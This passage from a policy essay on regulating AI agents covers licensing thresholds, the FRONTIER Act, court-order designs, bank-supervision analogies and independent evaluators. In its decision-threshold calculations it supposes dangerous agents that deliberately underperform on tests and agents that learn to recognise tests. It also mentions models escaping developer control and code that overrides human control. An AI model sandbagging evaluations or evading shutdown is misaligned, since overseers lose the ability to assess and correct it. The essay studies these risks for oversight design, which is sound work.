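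The thresholds are poorly matched. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second has roughly the computing power of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips and would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the compute licence would cover many centres that could hardly train a model that needs a licence. The web agent's model, at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need no training licence, so the start-up would need no application licence either. The ban on AI improving AI would outlaw much of what leading laboratories now do daily. ControlAI may well intend that, but it means the proposal would halt current development as well as create a licensing system.

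Any licensing system also favours companies that can afford lawyers and long delays, and it requires a regulator with enough expertise to refuse an application. The best argument for licensing is that some harms can't be reversed, so a check after release comes too late. That argument is much weaker for an agent that can do no worse than lose its owner $500.

Suspension stops a released agent temporarily, while withdrawal removes it for good. Customers bear much of the disruption. If a regulator suspended the furniture shop's agent, somebody would have to take over every three-week claim still open with a courier. The Singapore report leaves retiring agents to future work, but lists what it would involve: revoking credentials, ending background tasks and helper agents, and keeping the evidence. A suspension order that doesn't cover these steps could leave part of the agent running.

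### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents that can write and run new code. These agents are the highest of five levels in their ranking, which starts with models that only produce text. At the lower levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block messages to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create functions nobody foresaw, including ones that override human control.

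Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They accept that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful, but find that it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy, and they see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

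The definition is inconsistent. In one place it covers agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table of levels it covers any agent that creates and runs new code. The broader version would include every serious programming agent, while the narrower one might exclude a programming agent in a sealed environment, because the seal is a constraint set in advance.

Programming agents also have benefits that were harder to see in early 2025. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes, though these customers chose the setting and may differ in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues note that supporters of full autonomy hope for much more, including help with climate change and hunger, but reply that people should keep some control over even the most advanced systems. The approval studies show, however,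 that a person can be formally in control and still stop very little. Mitchell and colleagues' argument supports limits that an agent's own code cannot change better than it supports a ban on agents that write code.

### Matching the measure to the trigger

Which organisation should act depends on what triggers the stricter rules. If an agent becomes more capable, its provider should test and secure it, because customers can't inspect the model. If a customer widens the agent's permissions, the customer should set limits, because the provider may not know about the change.

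The bicycle-bag company's purchasing agent could go through three escalations. It starts in the lighter tier, where its provider registers it, a log is kept, and the owner approves each payment in advance.

| Trigger | Who must act | New duties |
|---|---|---|
| The owner lets it restock supplies without approval | The bag company | Caps of $500 a payment and $4,000 a week; approval for new suppliers |
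| It begins negotiating with suppliers' agents | The bag company and the agent's provider | Verifiable identity and authority, matching records, a stop drill |
| A new model inside it proves able to break into company networks | The agent's provider and the model's developer | Independent evaluation, stronger security, a safety case; suspension if these fail |

If the owner checks the account every Friday, the weekly cap limits the loss to $4,000 even if every payment that week is a mistake. The cap would not prevent an intrusion, because the agent can break into a network without spending money, and testing the model's hacking ability would not have stopped it from paying a false invoice. The third escalation adds no paperwork for the bag company, because a bag maker cannot judge whether a model can break into networks.

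### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures assume that someone can change or switch off the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run a copy, remove its safeguards, and keep it after the developer withdraws the original. The Singapore report puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

Measures aimed at deployers still work when the model is free to download. The start-up behind the web agent is an ordinary company, so a regulator can make it keep logs, cap spending and test its stop button. A suspension order would also work against the start-up, but not against a fraudster with a private copy.

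Other companies can check users the regulator can't find. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies ask customers running agents on a large scale to prove that they keep records, and that banks and other services refuse agents without trusted identifiers. Small models escape the cloud check because they run on a single computer, and an agent can avoid the identifier check by using a website as a person would. Strict checks would also give a few large companies detailed knowledge of how everyone uses agents, and push users towards approved providers. Chan and colleagues would therefore consider limiting the identifier requirement to services with dangerous uses, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

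The developer can do more before release. The Singapore report recommends deliberately retraining the model for harmful purposes to see what a criminal could get out of it. It also rates filtering dangerous material out of the training data as the hardest safeguard to remove later. Filtering works better for knowledge of pathogens than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

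Open models trail closed ones by perhaps 3 to 12 months, which gives defenders some time. If a closed model is found to be able to break into a common type of server, the owners of those servers have that long to fix them before anyone can download a model that does the same. Once a model's weights are public, regulators cannot recall them, so requiring a licence before release is easier to justify for an open-weight model than for one that its developer can still switch off.

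## Who decides, on what evidence, and how a decision is reversed

A regulator that suspends the $20 web agent by mistake may bankrupt the start-up that sells it, but if it fails to suspend the agent when it should, it may find out only after people have been harmed. No procedure avoids both mistakes, so the first step is to decide how many of each to accept.

### When a risk is high enough to act on

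Let *p* be the probability that an agent is dangerous, *C* the cost of escalating a harmless agent, and *L* the loss from failing to escalate a dangerous one. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a dangerous case does 19 times as much harm as a needless escalation, the regulator should act whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. Waiting until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

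Suppose 10% of the agents a regulator reviews are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous agents and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 agents, it flags 80 dangerous ones and 90 harmless ones, so a flagged agent has a 47% chance of being dangerous. It clears 20 dangerous agents and 810 harmless ones, so a cleared agent has a 2.4% chance. If the threshold for stricter rules is a 5% chance of being dangerous, the regulator should escalate the flagged agents and leave the cleared ones alone. Before the test, every agent had a 10% chance and was above the threshold, so the test is useful mainly for identifying which agents can stay in the lighter tier.

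| Policy for 1,000 agents | Needless escalations | Dangerous agents missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate none | 0 | 100 | 1,900*C* |
| Escalate all | 900 | 0 | 900*C* |
| Escalate those flagged | 90 | 20 | 470*C* |
| Escalate those flagged, when 30% of dangerous agents underperform on purpose | 90 | 44 | 926*C* |

In the last row, the test detects only 56 of the 100 dangerous agents. A cleared agent then has a 5.2% chance of being dangerous, just above the threshold, so the regulator would do better to skip the test and escalate every agent. The threshold is crossed when about 28% of dangerous agents underperform on the test. Nobody knows the true share, so a regulator who suspects underperformance should keep some light duties, such as logging, on agents that the test has cleared.

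*C* depends on what escalation involves. An order to keep logs costs little, but a suspension might cost as much as the harm it prevents. The threshold would then be 50%, so a single positive test, which gives a probability of 47%, would not be enough. A second, independent positive result would raise the probability to 88%. The threshold also rises if the measure is less effective, from 5% to 9.5% if the stricter duties would prevent only half of the loss.

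None of this determines how large *L* is. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, recommends numerical estimates of harm where the evidence allows, as in aviation and nuclear safety, but accepts that the severity of losing control of an AI system is very hard to estimate. It calls the choice of an acceptable risk a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies. The formula can't answer that question, but anyone proposing a standard of proof can use it to see what ratio of costs they are assuming.

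### Automatic triggers in American banking

The simplest design is to apply stricter rules whenever a measurement crosses a set threshold. American bank regulators have worked this way since Congress introduced "prompt corrective action" in 1991, after critics blamed them for acting too late in the savings and loan crisis. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days.

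The 2008 financial crisis was the first real test of the trigger. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks met the trigger, and 270 of them (47%) failed. Another 25 banks failed without meeting it. The 299 banks that met the trigger but didn't fail were not all false alarms, since intervention may have saved some, but only 30 of them were clearly out of trouble by the end of the period.

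The trigger caught 270 of 295 bank failures, but many of them only when little could be done. Nearly half of the failures came within two quarters of the bank becoming undercapitalised. The deposit insurance fund lost a median of 27.7% of a failed bank's assets if the bank had gone through the process and 29.1% if it had not. GAO found no statistically significant difference in losses after allowing for the banks' condition.

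A bank's capital falls only when the bank records its losses, which happens after borrowers have stopped paying. Bad loans, a shortage of assets the bank could sell quickly and heavy lending to one sector all gave warning a year or two ahead. An AI regulator that escalated only after serious harm would repeat the mistake of relying on capital. Near misses and lengthening unsupervised runs are more like bad loans, which give earlier warning.

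Regulators still defended the system because it gave state officials the power to close a bank when they were under strong pressure to give it more time, and because it encouraged banks to hold more capital than the minimum. The first argument applies well to AI, because an official who wants to restrict a leading developer's best model will face a lot of pressure not to.

### A regulator's judgment

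Leaving the decision to experts instead also has a record in banking, and it isn't encouraging. Regulators did see trouble coming before 2008. GAO found that they had put 82.5% of 252 failed banks on a watch list within the two years before failure, at a median of 631 days ahead. But in a review of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last 180 days.

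The same thing happened in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. GAO notes that both had strong capital in 2022, so the automatic trigger did not help. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021, against a median of 33% at similar banks. It also reports that regulators had identified problems at both banks in the five years before they failed. But the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a warning to an enforcement action often contained no measurable criteria. According to GAO, the Reserve Bank of San Francisco began work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed the following March.

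GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on things other than capital, such as interest-rate risk and poor management, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. A list of factors like the EU AI Act's for designating models would have the Federal Reserve's problem unless somebody also specified how much evidence is enough and when a decision is due.

Officials with discretion can also act too quickly to be fair. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked access to them for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government gave no public explanation. *Leviathan Waking*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the administration's published policy gave Anthropic every reason to think it could release Fable without explicit approval. Whether or not the decision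 was right, other developers could not learn from it what they should do differently.

American law puts some limits on regulators' discretion. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how developers might challenge approval rules, such as licensing, as prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. They think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. They expect approval rules to survive if the procedure is fair. But an agency would need new legislation from Congress to impose such rules, because courts are reluctant to find large new powers in old laws.

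Some see slow rulemaking as the biggest obstacle. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before finalizing it, and a few new models may have come out by then. This is a reason to write the procedure into law and leave only the numbers to the agency.

### Anthropic's court standard

A third design gives the decision to a court instead of the regulator. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model.

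The procedure would also make a block harder to obtain. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking. In the formula's terms, the judge must weigh *C* but has no instruction to weigh *L*, though the $1 billion minimum ensures that *L* is large.

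If the court required danger to be more likely than not, as in most civil cases, it would be treating a missed catastrophe as no worse than a needless block. That might be right for $1 billion in damage, because blocking a model with hundreds of millions of users could easily cost as much, but it is hard to defend for an attack that kills thousands. The requirement that the danger be imminent is also a problem. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September was a serious warning, but nobody could have told a judge when a model would next need to be stopped.

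Anthropic has reasons to want a court involved. Besides the export controls, it has been fighting the Defense Department's decision to designate it a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Hashim, a critic of the draft, agrees that it looks like the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government, but says its provisions on security and containment failures are good. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a spokesperson defends the draft's contents as "sensible policies". A developer does need protection from arbitrary orders, but either a trial before an order or a prompt hearing after it can provide that.

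The main AI bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes that approach. Introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte with the Democrat Lori Trahan, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model first and defend the decision afterwards. Like the other text, it requires an imminent catastrophic risk and uses the figures of $1 billion and 50 people, so the two differ more over who has to be convinced, and when, than over what counts as dangerous. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

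| Design | Speed | Predictability | Room for error | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Immediate, once someone has measured | High | Little, because a poor measure misfires in every similar case | The developer can dispute only the measurement |
| Regulator's judgment | Days or years, depending on deadlines | Low without published reasons | The regulator can weigh other evidence in both directions | A hearing, then a court |
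| Court order | Probably weeks at best | The standard is public but the outcome is not | Good protection from needless blocks, poor protection from missed dangers | Fullest, and before the block starts |

One regime can use all three designs because a mistaken escalation does much more harm with some measures than with others. Crossing a numerical threshold could automatically require a provider to keep logs and submit its agent for testing, since an error there wastes a few weeks and perhaps $50,000. Suspension should be decided by a person who can look at the rest of the evidence and give reasons. A mistaken permanent withdrawal would do enough harm that a court should be able to review the decision before it becomes final.

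### Who produces the evidence

Developers have the most evidence, but they also have the strongest interest in making it look favorable. Government institutes don't have that interest, and they may know things that companies don't. Caputo and colleagues suggest that institutes supply information about what criminals and hostile states can already do, because testing the model alone doesn't show how much it would help them. But an institute can miss a lot if it tests a model for only a few weeks and with the developer's permission.

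Two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

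Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it, and they can't order the company to do anything. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access and power and still acted too late, so embedded evaluators will do little good unless somebody has to respond to what they find. Redactions weakened the public version of METR's earlier assessment, but they are a smaller problem for a regulator who gets the full text.

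Congress could make such access compulsory. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The hiring requirement would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

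Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour deadline but lets evaluators certify themselves. In both bills the developer can choose the evaluator and pay for the work. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In the earlier calculation, if an undemanding auditor catches 50% of dangerous agents instead of 80%, a cleared agent has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, so a regulator with a 5% threshold could no longer rely on a pass. Licensing reduces this problem, and so would having the regulator choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

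### Temporary orders and deadlines

A regulator with alarming but incomplete evidence needs a measure that it can impose quickly and that ends by itself. The FRONTIER Act sets out one in unusual detail:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
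- **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order and disclose the information behind it.
- **Final order.** This needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
- **Court review.** A developer can challenge a final order in court, but the order normally stays in force meanwhile. Violations cost up to $10 million a day.

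If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. That is tight, but the Federal Reserve might have finished its action against Silicon Valley Bank under such a timetable. The developer's main complaint would be that no court can review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaces it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks. For the web agent, with a hypothetical 10,000 customers, six weeks would cost about $300,000 in subscriptions, which a start-up might not survive. (The bill wouldn't apply to it in practice, because its model is far below 10²⁶ FLOP.)

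The Secretary's order could restrict a model only for particular users, purposes or means of access. A regulator of agents could likewise switch off the web agent's prepaid card and leave its browser running. A partial restriction lowers *C*, so the regulator can justify acting on weaker evidence.

### Returning to the lighter tier

If stricter duties never end, a provider is punished for a false alarm and has one less reason to fix a real problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would be enough. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request within 14 days.

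Orders under the act also expire unless the Secretary justifies them again, while an EU designation lasts until the provider brings new evidence. Expiry suits a suspension, which does damage every day it continues. Having to justify inexpensive duties such as logging again would waste the regulator's time, so it is reasonable to make the provider apply to have them lifted.

One good test result shouldn't be enough to return an agent to lighter rules. In the earlier example, a flagged agent has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If it passes a second test of the same quality, the chance is still 16%, well above 5%, and another pass lowers it to 4%. These figures assume the tests are independent, which they aren't if the agent has learned to recognise them. A change to the agent itself is better evidence. If the furniture shop takes away its customer-service agent's browser and email account,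 the agent can no longer send customers' addresses to strangers, however it performs on a test.

The threshold for returning to lighter rules should also be lower than the threshold for moving to stricter ones. Suppose stricter rules apply from 50 points, and an agent whose true score is exactly 50 takes a test every quarter with a standard error of 3 points. If the same threshold applies in both directions, half of its results fall on each side, and it changes tier about every six months. If it returns to lighter rules only when it scores below 44, it has about a 2% chance of doing so each quarter and stays in the stricter tier for about 11 years on average. However, an agent with a true score of 47 that moved up because one result was high by chance would wait about a year and a half on average to come down, so its provider should be able to pay for a larger and more precise test.

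### Reviewing the line and policing its edge

Thresholds, like decisions, go out of date. In its comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California, LawAI expects that some systems above a threshold will turn out not to need special attention and that some below it will. It warns that lawmakers tend to leave out mechanisms for updating thresholds unless someone pushes for them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small companies from coming under the rules later. But Anthropic's compute figures suggest that the compute threshold is more likely to be too high than too low, and two years is a long time at the current pace of improvement. Under Anthropic's draft, Hashim reports, the Commerce Department could never set standards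 for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

An annual review that could raise or lower a threshold, with published reasons and a few months' notice of any change, would be better. Individual agents need scheduled checks too. Caputo and colleagues propose classifying a system at fixed points from before training until after release, so that a developer can't avoid a review by never announcing a change.

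Providers will try to stay just below any threshold, which is a problem when they can do so without reducing the danger. Banks hold extra capital to keep clear of the trigger, as the law intends, and the extra capital makes them safer. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP avoids the American thresholds without making its model any safer. Where possible, a regulator should choose measures that a provider can improve only by reducing the danger, such as a cap on what an agent can spend.

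The FRONTIER Act closes two other ways around its rules. It counts a company's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates, over three years, so splitting the company or delaying a purchase gains little. Unless an order specifies otherwise, it also covers new versions of a restricted model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A regulator can also check its own records for signs of avoidance. If 30 providers report time horizons between 36 and 40 hours and only four report between 40 and 44, some of the 30 have probably aimed to stay below 40, and the regulator should retest a few of them itself.
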